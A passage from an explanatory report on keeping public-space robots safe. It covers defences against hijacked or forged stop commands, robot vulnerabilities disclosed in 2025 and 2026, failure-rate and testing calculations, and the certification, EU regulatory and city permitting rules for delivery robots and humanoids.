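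A company could still alter a log that makes it look bad. Each entry can include a cryptographic fingerprint of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. The company could recalculate the whole chain, but if it sends the latest fingerprint to a regulator every day, the regulator could detect the change.

Wilkins reports that San Francisco's transport agency created a separate category for driverless-car incidents after complaints about unplanned stops increased. The agency's records can show when a dispatcher called Waymo, but not when the car received an order or why it stayed where it was. Waymo holds that information, and the public can see little of it. Hatlestad (2026) writes in *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* that Waymo has to report its cars' stoppages to the state but has redacted how long they last.

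The car's log from the Phoenix incident could show whether the car detected the tape, when it recognised the officer's signal and who ordered it to back away. The Austin Chronicle reports that officials in Austin want better access to company data. For incidents like the one in Phoenix, they would need only a few minutes of the log, which a company could release without disclosing where its other passengers had travelled.

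## Stopping safely when security has failed

The rules for conflicting orders work only if each order comes from the person or system named in it. If an intruder can impersonate the remote staff, the robot may follow the rules correctly and still obey the intruder. Makers therefore have to keep intruders out and make sure that the robot can still stop when one gets in.

### What a firewall does

A firewall is a filter between two networks. It compares each message with a list of rules, such as which addresses may connect to which service, and drops whatever the rules don't allow. A fleet company's firewall might let the control centre reach the robots and refuse everyone else.

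An employee may switch the firewall off to trace a fault and forget to switch it on again. A badly written rule may let strangers in or block genuine stop commands from the control centre. The firewall also filters only the traffic that passes through it. A firewall at the edge of the company's network can't stop a Bluetooth message from someone two metres from the robot, or commands from a laptop plugged into the robot. And because the firewall has to let the company's cloud service through, an intruder who takes over that service can get through too.

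TechRadar's *'Security of your network is essential to security of your robot'* describes a 2026 flaw in the software of Universal Robots, whose robot arms work beside people in factories. Anyone who could reach a certain service on the robot's controller could take over the controller without a password. Corporate firewalls typically block access to that service from the internet, but a compromised computer on the same factory network could still reach it.

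A safety function should work equally well whether the firewall is on, off or badly configured. The stop button still has to stop the wheels, and the robot still has to brake for a child, even when an intruder is already on the network.

### Three threats to stopping

| Threat | Main defence | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a stop | A local stop button wired to the safety controller | Prevent remote staff from stopping the robot |
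| Forging a stop | Authenticated messages with protection against replay | Press the button on one robot, or jam its radio |
| Taking control of motion | Speed and force limits that no network command can raise | Drive the robot slowly to a bad place |

An attacker can block the real operator by jamming the radio, overloading a server or forcing the operator off the link. *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), from Spain's cybersecurity agency INCIBE, describes the third method. The Vision 60 is a four-legged robot used by armed forces and security teams. An attacker on its local network could disconnect the operator and prevent them from regaining control.

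A heartbeat protects against jamming because the robot stops when the messages stop arriving. It does not help if an attacker impersonates the operator and sends heartbeats that the robot accepts. A hardwired button works in both cases, as long as its circuit to the brakes bypasses the network and the main computer.

Yarbo's yard robots lacked this protection. They weigh about 90 kg and mow lawns or shovel snow, and some work at businesses and on university campuses, according to Sims's *Your Yarbo lawnmower is a backdoor into your Wi-Fi network*. The security researcher Andreas Makris found that he could control them over the internet. A remote command could release the emergency button after someone had pressed it, according to Infobae's *Así le pasó por encima un cortacésped* (2026). In a demonstration with the blades off, Makris drove a mower onto the chest of a journalist lying in its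 path.

ISO requires a person to reset an emergency stop at the button. This rule also improves security when the latched button holds a contact open in the safety circuit, because no message can close that contact. But if the button only sends a signal to the software, an intruder who controls the software can ignore the signal.

INCIBE reports that another flaw in the Vision 60 let anyone on its internal Wi-Fi steer the robot or trigger its emergency stop without logging in. An attacker could use a false stop to strand a delivery robot on a railway crossing or make a legged robot fall. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of four-legged robots, treats loss of balance as a danger that general work on robot security tends to neglect.

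The control centre and the robot can authenticate messages by sharing a secret key and replacing the checksum with a code that depends on both the message and the key. Someone without the key cannot produce the right code.

A stranger could still record a genuine message and send it again later. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025) reports that an earlier version of the robot had neither encryption nor authentication on its control link, so an attacker could copy the operator's traffic and send any valid command. Authentication alone would not stop an exact copy, because the copy would contain a correct authentication code. The message also needs a sequence number or time stamp, which the code must cover so that an attacker cannot change it undetected.

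In a demonstration for Yicai Global's *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn*, a researcher took over a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree. The robot stopped responding to its own controller and rushed at the reporter, swinging its fist.

An intruder who controls the planning software can override any speed limit set there. The safety controller, which sits between the main computer and the motors, therefore has to enforce the limit, and it needs its own speed sensor so that the intruder cannot feed it false readings. A network command may lower the limit, for example near a school, and later restore it, but must never raise it above a ceiling that a technician can change only at the robot.

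Suppose the example robot's motors could reach 3 metres per second, twice its normal speed. Without the speed ceiling, an intruder could raise its kinetic energy from 56 to 225 joules and its braking distance from 0.56 to 2.25 metres. If the safety controller enforces the ceiling and also runs obstacle detection, a hijacked robot remains slow and brakes for people, but the intruder can still park it on a kerb ramp or a railway track.

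Humanoids are harder to limit. A robot that stumbles has to move its limbs quickly to stay upright, so a speed limit low enough to make a punch harmless could also make it fall. Limiting the force of its arms helps, but a robot that carries heavy boxes needs strong arms.

### When should a stop require identification?

Proving who sent a stop command can take too long, even though security engineers want such proof for every command. If the stop button required a code, most passers-by wouldn't know it. If someone who did took five seconds to enter it, the example robot would travel 7.5 metres in that time.

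A robot can check the authentication code on a message from remote staff in a few thousandths of a second. The delays come from forgotten passwords, locked accounts and expired certificates. Remote staff should therefore identify themselves at the start of a shift, so that the console can authenticate each stop command automatically. A robot could also accept a command to stop, but never a command to move, under a recently expired certificate.

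If stopping a robot requires no identification, a stranger could halt a fleet. Whether this is practical depends on how many robots one action can stop. Someone walking from robot to robot, at five minutes each, would need more than 80 hours to press the buttons on 1,000 robots. A forged command to the whole fleet takes a second and could cause a mass stop like the one that blocked streets in Wuhan.

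The usual compromise is to let anyone trigger a local stop but authenticate remote stop commands. Rejecting a genuine local stop may leave a person trapped, which is worse than delaying one robot by accepting a false one. A false stop sent to the whole fleet can block ambulances across a city, so a short authentication check is worth the delay.

Bluetooth and Wi-Fi count as remote, even though they work only nearby, because their signals pass through walls and one transmitter can reach many robots. The company can let any one employee stop a single robot but require two to confirm a stop of the entire fleet. Waiting for the second confirmation may delay the stop by 20 seconds when a dangerous update has reached every robot, so both employees have to be on duty.

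Police and fire services also need to stop robots remotely, but giving every station a password creates hundreds that someone could steal or share. A company can limit the damage from a misused password by making each one work only in a single district, and only for orders that stop robots or keep them out of an area.

Authentication cannot prevent jamming, so a robot that stops when its link fails will also stop when someone deliberately jams the link. This is another reason for the robot to move to a safe spot before it waits, since a jammer then cannot choose exactly where the robot stops.

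Restarting should always require more proof than stopping. After a suspected intrusion, a robot should stay parked until a technician has checked its software, because the intruder may be able to send a resume command that looks genuine.

### What researchers found in 2025 and 2026

Pudu, a Chinese company, makes service robots for restaurants and hospitals. According to Red Hot Cyber, a researcher known as BobDaHacker reported in August 2025 that an outsider could send Pudu's robots to the wrong destination or disable a restaurant's whole fleet. Pudu did not answer the researcher's first emails or later ones to more than 50 employees. According to BobDaHacker's *I Hacked BellaBot and Every Robot from China's Biggest Robotics Company*, Pudu replied within 48 hours after the researcher warned its customers, including a Japanese group with over 7,000 restaurants.

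Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reported that Unitree's Go1 robot dog had an apparent backdoor, a hidden means of access that let outsiders spy on customers. In September 2025, Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the wireless set-up of four newer Unitree models, two of them humanoids. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reported that the flaw gave an attacker complete control of a robot, and that an infected robot could infect others nearby. The researchers had contacted Unitree in May, but the company stopped answering in July. Nine days after they made the flaw public, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes.

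Encryption alone did not protect these robots. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) examined one of the affected models, the G1, and found critical weaknesses despite two layers of encryption.

Unitree handled a later report better. In August 2026, Olivier Laflamme disclosed two ways to take over the computer that controls the G1 EDU's movement. One relied on a Unitree cloud service that did not check whether a user owned the robot. Unitree had fixed that check in July, but nobody had confirmed a complete fix on the robot itself when The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) appeared. Laflamme called his collaboration with Unitree close to ideal, according to Security Affairs' *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*. On 1 September, Unitree released new software that reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme had not checked it, according to *Hacked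 robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) on Modern Robotics & A.I., a small news site.

In its initial fixes, Yarbo gave each robot its own password in place of shared ones and closed its remote diagnostic connections. It kept some remote access but promised to control it more tightly and keep records of its use, according to TechRadar's *Attack of the AI lawnmowers?*. Universal Robots released a patch. INCIBE's two advisories on the Vision 60, issued nine months apart, both state that nobody has reported a solution and record no known attacks.

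If a fleet shares one password, someone who takes apart one robot can gain access to all of them. Separate credentials help only if the server checks which robot each one may control. Shark's robot vacuum cleaners had individual certificates, but a certificate from one could be used to send commands to others, Modern Robotics & A.I. reports. Shark fixed this on its servers, so owners did not have to install anything.

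The same article cites a database, launched in December 2026, of published flaws. Of 255 records specific to robots, 167 described flaws that an attacker could use over a network without logging in, and only 127 had a confirmed fix. The database's compilers judged that 81 could seriously affect physical safety.

These figures count published flaws, not attacks, and researchers do not choose robots at random. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who runs a robot security company, told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree because its robots are available and affordable. Robots that are expensive or only for rent may have as many flaws that nobody outside the company has looked for. Still, the cases show that an intruder can reach the motors of several commercial robots, so designers cannot dismiss the possibility when they plan a stop.

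### Updates that break the stop

Most repairs arrive as software updates, which can damage a stop function. Suppose an update makes obstacle detection 0.3 seconds slower. The example robot still stops for people, so a quick check finds nothing wrong, but it travels 45 centimetres further before stopping.

An update can also undo a security fix. According to Sims, when Yarbo owners changed the shared password or removed the backdoor, the next update reversed the change.

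Attackers could also modify Unitree's update files, and the robots would trust the altered files, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database. In February 2026, the flaw appeared to affect all the company's current products. At that time, nobody had publicly documented a way to get an altered file into the update process, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026).

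A digital signature prevents this kind of tampering. The maker signs each update with a private key that it never puts on a robot, and the robot checks the signature with a public key that cannot create signatures. The robot should also refuse older versions, because an attacker could otherwise reinstall genuine software with a known flaw. If the maker has to withdraw a bad update, it can sign the previous software again under a higher version number.

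A signature proves where an update came from, but the update may still be faulty. The robot should install updates only while parked, then perform a test stop and compare its stopping distance with that of the previous test. If the distance has grown, the robot should not leave the depot.

A change to safety software may require a new assessment, which tempts makers to leave known security flaws in place. Using separate computers for communications and safety reduces this problem, because the maker can update the communications computer every week and the safety controller rarely, and only through a cable. Updating the safety controllers of 1,000 robots this way takes 250 hours at 15 minutes each, but an intruder cannot change their software remotely.

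### IEC 62443, IEC TS 63074 and the Cyber Resilience Act

IEC 62443 is a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems. Companies that follow it group parts of a system with similar security needs into zones and control the connections between zones. On a robot, the safety controller could be one zone and the customer app another. Four security levels describe the threat a zone should withstand, from someone who causes harm by accident to a skilled group with extensive resources.

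Part 3-3 of the series also requires that access controls not block essential functions and that a flood of network traffic not prevent a safety function from acting. A hardwired stop easily meets both requirements, but a stop command in a password-protected app does not.

IEC TS 63074, a 2023 technical specification, applies this thinking to machinery. Makers who follow it identify the threats and weaknesses that could disable or degrade a safety function, and choose countermeasures that do not themselves impair that function, as a virus scan that delays the brakes would. Both documents are voluntary unless a law, contract or customer requires them, so neither has a date of application.

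The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is binding and covers most products with digital elements that connect to a device or network, including delivery robots and humanoids. It exempts products developed exclusively for defence or national security, and cars covered by the EU's vehicle approval rules, which have their own security requirements.

Its main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Makers must then sell products without known exploitable flaws, protect them against unauthorised access and keep their essential functions available during an attack. They must provide security updates for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. Where feasible, they must separate these from updates that add features, so that fleet companies can fix a security flaw without also accepting changes to how their robots drive. Makers must also publish a contact address for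 reports of flaws, so researchers would no longer have to guess which employee to contact.

The duty to report attacks began earlier, on 11 September 2026, and also covers products already on the market. A maker that learns of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A researcher who takes over their own robot does not trigger this duty, because the law requires evidence of a malicious attack. Flaws like Pudu's could therefore stay out of the official reports until someone misuses them.

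The EU Machinery Regulation also requires that malicious interference with a machine's controls not create a dangerous situation. This rule applies from 20 January 2027, according to HeadTopics' *ロボットの認識・動作に及ぶサイバーリスク、VicOneが実機を用いた攻撃デモで可視化…RoboNext2026*.

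## How a stop function is tested and certified

Before a robot is used in public, its maker has to show that the stop function works and will keep working after thousands of hours in rain and dust. The maker lists the ways the robot could hurt someone, decides how reliable each safety function has to be, and gathers evidence that it meets that requirement.

### From hazard to required reliability

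The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), sets out the first part of this work, the risk assessment. A maker must define how people will use the machine, including misuse that results from "readily predictable human behaviour". For a delivery robot, this presumably includes children climbing on it. The maker then identifies the hazards and estimates how likely and how severe each injury would be. The maker must remove hazards where possible, protect people from those that remain, and rely on warnings only for the risk that is left. Limiting a robot's speed therefore comes before adding a flashing light.

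Where a safety function has to reduce the risk, ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related control systems, sets the required reliability with three questions. Their answers lead to a performance level from a (lowest) to e (highest). For the example robot, they could look like this:

| Hazard | Could the injury be serious? | Are people often exposed? | Can they usually avoid it? | Required level |
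|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lid pinches a customer's fingers | No | No | Yes | a |
| The robot rolls down a ramp after losing power | Yes | No | No | d |
| The robot drives into an alert adult | Yes | Yes | Yes | d |
| The robot drives into a toddler | Yes | Yes | No | e |

The same stop function protects the adult and the toddler, but level e allows only a tenth as many failures as level d. Toddlers will certainly be on the sidewalk, so level e seems right unless the maker can change one of the other answers in the risk assessment. For example, if the robot slowed to 0.5 metres per second, a padded front might rule out serious injury.

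### Performance levels and integrity levels

A dangerous failure leaves a safety function unable to work when needed. A broken wire that stops the robot is a safe failure. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, rates reliability by safety integrity level (SIL) instead of performance level, but both scales use the hourly rate of dangerous failures.

| Performance level | Nearest SIL | Dangerous failures per million hours | Dangerous failures a year in 1,000 robots running 4,000 hours each |
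|---|---|---|---|
| a | None | 10 to 100 | 40 to 400 |
| b | 1 | 3 to 10 | 12 to 40 |
| c | 1 | 1 to 3 | 4 to 12 |
| d | 2 | 0.1 to 1 | 0.4 to 4 |
| e | 3 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.04 to 0.4 |

SIL 4 is ten times stricter than SIL 3 and has no equivalent performance level. For functions needed less than once a year, such as a sprinkler system, IEC 61508 has a separate scale based on the chance of failure each time the function is needed. A robot stops for people every day, so the scale based on failures per hour applies.

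To see how a maker reaches a level, suppose one channel from the stop button to the brake fails dangerously once in 30 years of continuous running, or 3.8 times per million hours. That is level b. With a second, identical channel, the function is lost only if both fail before anyone notices the first failure. The rate of such losses is roughly the square of one channel's failure rate multiplied by the time between tests. This gives about 0.13 per million hours with yearly tests and about 0.0003 with nightly tests.

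But some events disable both channels at once, such as water in a shared connector. If these account for 2% of failures, they add about 0.08 failures per million hours, however often the maker tests the stop function. The total is then about 0.2 with yearly tests (level d) and 0.08 with nightly tests (level e). Separate connectors would then help much more than better buttons. The standard also sets conditions for the circuit's structure and self-checks, so a low failure rate is not enough to qualify for a level.

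These rates describe hardware that breaks at random. A software error causes the same failure every time the same situation arises. The standards address such errors through rules on how engineers write, review and test safety software, and the result cannot be expressed as an hourly rate. Nothing had broken in the Cruise taxi that dragged a woman in San Francisco, so even brakes certified to the highest level would not have prevented the dragging.

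### Four dangerous failures a year

The fleet in the table runs for four million hours a year. If its stop function only just meets level d, at one dangerous failure per million hours, the company may have four dangerous failures a year.

A failed stop function causes injury only if someone needs it before the fault is found. Suppose that the planning software normally brakes for people but misses one every 100 hours, leaving the safety controller to stop the robot. The company tests each robot every night. A robot runs for about 11 hours a day, so it drives for an average of 5.5 hours between the failure and the test. The chance that it meets a person its planning software misses during those hours is about 5.5%. Four dangerous failures a year would therefore lead to about one collision every four and a half years. If one collision in ten injures somebody, the fleet would injure about one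 person every 45 years this way.

Without the nightly test, a failure would usually go unnoticed until it caused a collision. The same fleet would have about four collisions a year and an injury every two and a half years. The test therefore prevents more injuries than moving from the worst rate in level d to the worst rate in level e, which would cut injuries by a factor of ten.

The calculation leaves out every injury that happens while the stop function is working. For example, a child can run out within the robot's 0.9-metre stopping distance, or a dirty sensor can fail to detect the child.

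### What 3,000 faultless stops prove

A maker could also skip the calculations and simply test the robot. Suppose its stop function fails once in 1,000 stops. The chance that it works n times in a row is 0.999 to the power of n. For 100 stops this is 90%, so a demonstration with 100 perfect stops would hardly count against such a failure rate. The chance falls to 5% when

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

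After about 3,000 trials without a failure, the maker can claim with 95% confidence that the robot fails to stop less than once in 1,000 attempts. Statisticians call this the "rule of three", because the number of faultless trials needed is about three divided by the failure rate being claimed.

A single failure during the trials raises the required number of stops to about 4,700. A robot that meets the requirement can also easily fail the test. One that fails on average once in 2,000 stops, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 stops without a failure.

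At one stop a minute, 3,000 trials take 50 hours, which is practical. Showing fewer than one failure in a million stops would take three million trials, or more than five years of continuous testing. Showing that a robot meets level d takes about three million hours of driving without a dangerous failure. The fleet of 1,000 robots would need nine months to drive that long. Nobody could change the stop function during that time, and the test would take place among the people the function is meant to protect.

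Makers calculate a stop function's failure rate from data on its parts, because parts can be tested much faster than a robot on a street. A machine that presses a button once a second completes a million presses in 12 days, and a supplier can run many such machines at once.

Trials also support claims only about conditions like those tested. If a maker carries out all 3,000 stops on a dry laboratory floor, the results show little about how the robot would stop on a ramp covered in wet leaves. The maker should spread the trials over different slopes, loads, surfaces and battery charges, although this leaves only a few for each combination.

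### Breaking the robot on purpose

Waiting for a rare fault takes years, so engineers cause it deliberately and check the response, a method called fault injection. For the example robot, with a half-second timeout and a default of stopping in place, a test plan could include these faults:

| Fault | How to cause it | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Lost link | Block the radio signal while the robot is driving at full speed | It stops within 1.6 metres and ignores old commands when the link returns |
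| Slow link | Delay every message by one second | It rejects the messages and stops as if the link were lost |
| Frozen software | Pause the planning program but leave the computer running | The motors stop when no new command arrives |
| Broken wire | Unplug one channel of the stop button | It stops and refuses to restart until someone repairs the wire |
| Joined wires | Connect the two wires of one loop, then press the button | The other channel stops it and the mismatch blocks a restart |
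| Dead battery | Disconnect the battery on a downhill ramp | The spring brake stops the robot and holds it |

The effect of a fault can depend on when it occurs. A software freeze is harmless while the robot is waiting at the kerb, but a freeze just after the software has ordered full speed tests the motor timer. Testers should therefore repeat each fault at random moments. They should also combine faults, for instance by pausing the software and then pressing the stop button. Twenty faults make 190 pairs, so the maker has to pick the pairs most likely to occur together.

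A test of one safeguard can also give a false sense of security if another safeguard is stopping or holding the machine. The engineer at Lac-Mégantic tested his hand brakes while the air brakes were holding the train. To test a robot's spring brake, the tester has to disable the motor braking first.

Fault injection and repeated trials complement each other. Fault injection shows how the robot responds to a fault that may occur once in a decade, but it does not measure how often the fault occurs, and it covers only faults that someone has thought of. The Machinery Regulation requires makers to let users test the safety functions where applicable, and to supply the special equipment needed. A fleet company could then repeat the most important tests after each software update.

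### Which standard covers which robot

No single standard covers every robot on a sidewalk. The main ones differ in scope and in how far their committees have got:

| Standard | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482:2014 | Personal care robots | Published |
| ISO 13482, revised edition | Service robots for personal and professional use | Final draft, still unpublished in September 2026 |
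| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Published; current edition from 2023 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that have to balance | Unpublished, with no date announced |
| ISO/TR 4448-1 | Overview of robots on public pathways | Published in August 2024 |
| UL 3300 | Service, education and entertainment robots for consumers and businesses | Published |
| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous products, mainly driverless vehicles | Published; third edition from 2023 |
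| IEEE 7009-2024 | Fail-safe mechanisms in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems of all kinds | Published in July 2024 |

The revised ISO 13482 has many exclusions, so it may not apply to a delivery robot even though it seems the obvious standard for one. A draft circulated for voting, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), excludes robots faster than 20 km/h, flying robots, and robots for the military or "public force". It also sets no requirements for taking part in road traffic, which every delivery robot does when it crosses a street. Separate standards cover many cleaning robots and self-driving "Cargo e-Transporters", a term that may well describe a delivery robot. The maker has to determine which standard applies before it can start on the requirements.

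Standards for factory robots are a poor substitute for standards written for public space. A working draft that accompanies ISO 3691-4, ISO's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots*, defines an industrial environment as a workplace that excludes the public or restricts its access. A certificate under such a standard is good evidence that a robot's brakes work, but not that the robot can respond safely to something like a pushchair.

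Humanoids have the largest gap in published standards. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a trade-magazine guide, reports that the guide examined five ISO documents on humanoids and legged robots and found that none had been published. The summary is a weak source, but ISO's project page supports this for one of the five, listing the revised ISO 13482 as a final draft awaiting approval. The guide considers ISO 25785-1 the most likely standard for a humanoid that walks around a factory. The same robot would need a different standard in a restaurant, because the rules depend on what a robot does rather than how it looks.

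IEEE 7009-2024 is the only standard in the table devoted to fail-safe design. Its working group received approval in 2017 and took seven years to complete it. According to IEEE (2024), the standard gives developers, users and regulators a baseline of methods for building fail-safe mechanisms. In *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, the group's chair, Wallace, describes a list of 505 publications that informed the standard and a planned extension. Only 70 are empirical studies, while 365 are systematic reviews and similar syntheses. Wallace warns that a listed publication did not necessarily influence the text.

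IEEE 7009 is free to read, but ISO charges 135 Swiss francs for ISO/TR 4448-1, a 24-page document that contains no requirements because it is a technical report. A resident who wants to know what rules a robot on their street has to meet may need to buy several such documents.

### Bystanders in the old and new ISO 13482

Salvini and colleagues argued in *On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces* (2021) that ISO 13482:2014 could not guarantee people's safety in public spaces. They wrote that the standard lacks requirements to protect pedestrians and bystanders because it is based on the implicit assumption that streets present the same hazards as homes and offices. The differences they name are crowds, social norms such as how close one may come to a stranger, and people who misbehave.

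A stop function that works perfectly in a living room can fail in public space. In a dense crowd, a robot that brakes for everyone within a metre may never move, and the person behind may trip over it. A robot that passes too close to someone can make them step into the road, even if it never touches them. Stopping also doesn't help once a teenager has kicked the robot onto its side.

The revision only partly addresses the criticism. The foreword to the 2024 draft lists the main changes: a new structure, new clauses on cyber security and on sharing lifts, detailed rules for wearable robots, and the removal of robots that carry people. It does not list crowds or social norms. The draft has clauses on people's awareness of robots, on stability after a collision and on unauthorised use, so a maker who follows it has to consider some kinds of misbehaviour. However, none of its headings mentions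 crowds or bystanders, and under a footnote on body measurements, makers should consider elderly people and children as "intended users", not as passers-by.

Salvini and colleagues also suggested a new standard dedicated to public spaces. The ISO 4448 series could become one, but its published first part only gives an overview.

In Europe, the Machinery Regulation protects every "exposed person", meaning anyone in the danger zone, whether or not they use the machine. A maker must therefore protect bystanders even if the standard offers no guidance on how to do so.

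### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The Regulation replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. It covers delivery robots, commercial sweepers, humanoids in restaurants and patrol robots in shopping malls, but not cars approved under the EU's vehicle rules or machines designed specifically for police or military use. Robots that makers placed on the market under the old directive may stay in circulation, so robots made under both sets of rules will operate in public for years.

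An interrupted, restored or fluctuating network connection must not lead to a hazardous situation. The robot must not start unexpectedly, and nothing may prevent it from stopping once it has received a stop command. These requirements do not require the robot to stop whenever the connection fails, so it may clear a crossing before stopping.

A stricter rule requires remote-controlled machines to stop "automatically and immediately" if the driver loses control or if no validation signal arrives within a specified time. In effect, the machine needs a heartbeat signal and a watchdog timer, and the maker chooses the timeout. Stopping immediately is suitable on a sidewalk but not on a railway track.

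An autonomous mobile machine must have a supervisory function "where relevant". This lets a remote supervisor receive information and alerts, and stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position. The machine must carry out its safety functions by itself even when the supervisor gives an order, which matches the principle that remote staff should not be able to overrule the safety controller.

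Two sentences in this rule could cause trouble. The first allows remote actions only while the supervisor can see the machine's surroundings and its protective devices are working. Read literally, this would block a remote stop when the camera fails, which is when a supervisor may most want one. A sensible reading would restrict only starting and moving. Under the second, the machine must not be able to operate if the supervisory function is inactive. If a lost link makes the function inactive, the robot has to stop operating, but halting in the middle of a road could breach the rule on communication failures. Makers can meet both requirements if authorities accept that a robot may reach a safe spot before it stops operating.

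A remote assistant is permitted only to stop, start or park the robot. An assistant who draws a path around roadworks may count as a driver under the stricter rules for remote control.

The Regulation requires machines to have an emergency stop unless it would not reduce the risk, but it exempts the travelling function of mobile machines. A street sweeper needs an emergency stop for its brushes, while separate braking rules cover its wheels. A maker could arguably sell a delivery robot without an emergency stop button, although a standard or a customer may still require one.

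Under the Regulation's rules on protection against corruption, connecting another device to the robot must not create a hazardous situation. The maker must identify the software and data that safety depends on and protect them against accidental and deliberate changes. The robot must be able to show which safety software it is running and must collect evidence of any intervention, legitimate or not. Records of safety software uploads must remain available for five years. These rules would help expose an update that slowed a robot's obstacle detection, but the records serve only to prove compliance to a national authority, and the Regulation gives an injured pedestrian no right to see them.

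**Self-evolving safety functions.** A machine may not change its own settings or rules, even while learning, if the change could lead to a hazardous situation. For example, a robot could learn to prefer a street that is usually empty, but not to brake later there. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must also record the data behind the decisions of their software-based safety systems, and the maker must ensure that these records are kept for a year.

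### When an outside body must assess

Makers of most machines may assess them themselves, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark. The Machinery Regulation requires an independent assessor, called a notified body, only for certain categories:

| Product | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Safety functions with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning | Always a notified body |
| Person detectors and safety logic units sold as separate components | The maker, if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements; otherwise a notified body |
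| Machines on neither list, including an ordinary delivery robot | The maker |

Harmonised standards are European standards that give a maker a legal presumption of compliance once the EU has published their references. ISO prepared the revised ISO 13482 partly for this purpose. While the revision remains unpublished, the maker of a delivery robot can still do its own assessment of the robot, but has to justify its choices without that presumption.

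Whether a robot with learned software needs outside assessment can depend on the word "self-evolving", which the Regulation's list of definitions does not include. Many robots detect pedestrians with a neural network that the maker trains in advance and that does not change after the sale. Such a network needs no outside assessment if "self-evolving" covers only systems that keep learning, but needs it if the word covers any behaviour produced by machine learning. The broader reading protects the public better, because a trained network is hard to check whether or not it is still learning. Makers can avoid the question with a conventional safety controller that stops the robot without using the network.

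According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, the Regulation is due to include the AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI by August 2028, and the maker will then in principle need one assessment instead of two.

A notified body may not design, sell, use or advise on the machines it assesses, and its assessors' pay must not depend on what they conclude. The maker still chooses the body and pays its fees, which gives the body some reason to be lenient. Even so, an outsider is more likely than the design team to question an assumption shared throughout the company.

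An approval also applies to the robot as the maker sold it. If a fleet company later makes a change that the maker did not foresee and that is dangerous enough to require new protective devices, the company takes on the maker's legal duties and has to assess the robot again. Fitting a heavier cargo box that makes the robot less stable could be such a change.

### Certified parts or a safety case?

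A company can support its claim that a robot is safe either by building the stop function from certified parts or by writing a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the robot is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place.

The argument for certified parts is that outsiders can check them. One laboratory measures a brake against a fixed limit, and a second laboratory can repeat the measurement. A brake maker with 500 customers needs to certify the design only once. Small robot companies benefit most because they could not afford to test every part themselves.

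Certifying a component does not show that the robot is safe where it operates. A certified spring brake would not have saved the delivery robot that a train destroyed in Miami. A robot built entirely from certified components can also be unsafe if, for example, its sensor detects people at 1 metre but its brakes need 1.2 metres to stop it.

A safety case starts from the street. For the example robot, part of it could look like this:

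| Claim | Evidence | Assumption that could prove false |
|---|---|---|
| It stops before it hits a pedestrian | Failure-rate calculation, 3,000 test stops | Nobody approaches faster than 1.5 metres per second |
| It does not choose to stop on a railway track | Map of the tracks, tests of the fallback | Its position is accurate to within 2 metres |
| Staff reach a stranded robot within 20 minutes | Records of past rescues | No more than five robots need help at once |

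Writing down the assumptions is the most useful part, because no component test would have revealed them. The first assumption can fail because of a jogger, the second because of tall buildings, and the third because of a blackout like the one in San Francisco.

The main objection to a safety case is that the company writes it and wants to conclude that its system is safe. A British Nimrod surveillance aircraft that had a safety case caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the case was full of errors, that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and that they had left about 40% of the hazards open.

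UL 4600 is meant to prevent this by listing topics that a safety case must address and requiring an independent assessment. Koopman, who criticized the term "minimal risk condition", led the work on its first edition. But the standard sets no maximum level of risk, so two companies can follow it and still accept very different numbers of injuries.

Certification is stronger evidence than a safety case for the circuit from the button to the brake, where faults are well known and engineers can count them. Only a safety case can address whether the robot stops in the right place and what happens when 100 robots stop together. A careful company would use certified parts as evidence within the safety case and reopen the case whenever an incident disproves an assumption. For example, a safety case might claim that a stranded robot will be rescued within 20 minutes. If a robot spends 15 minutes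 on a railway track, that claim may still be true, but it is inadequate because a train can arrive sooner.

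## What cities and states require before robots may operate

A certified brake and a good safety case do not entitle a fleet company to use the sidewalk. The law deals separately with permission to sell a robot, permission to use it on public ground and permission to keep using it after an incident. In the European Union, for example, the CE mark lets a maker sell a delivery robot in every member state, but it gives the buyer no right to drive it through a particular city. That right comes from a city, county, state or national road authority, and the rules differ widely even within California:

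| Rules | On-board stop | If the link fails | Human presence | Reporting | Power to suspend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, sidewalk robots (2017) | Application explains how to stop the robot | No rule | Operator within 30 feet | Monthly, including malfunctions and collisions | City can suspend or revoke the permit |
| Los Angeles, sidewalk robots (2021) | No rule | No rule | Nobody beside the robot, but a staffed centre in the city | Collisions, vandalism and hacking | City can suspend or revoke the permit, shrink the fleet or clear an area |
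| San Mateo County, robots in businesses (2026) | Plan for emergency manual shutdown | None listed | Trained supervisor on the premises | Within five business days of an incident | County can suspend or revoke the permit |
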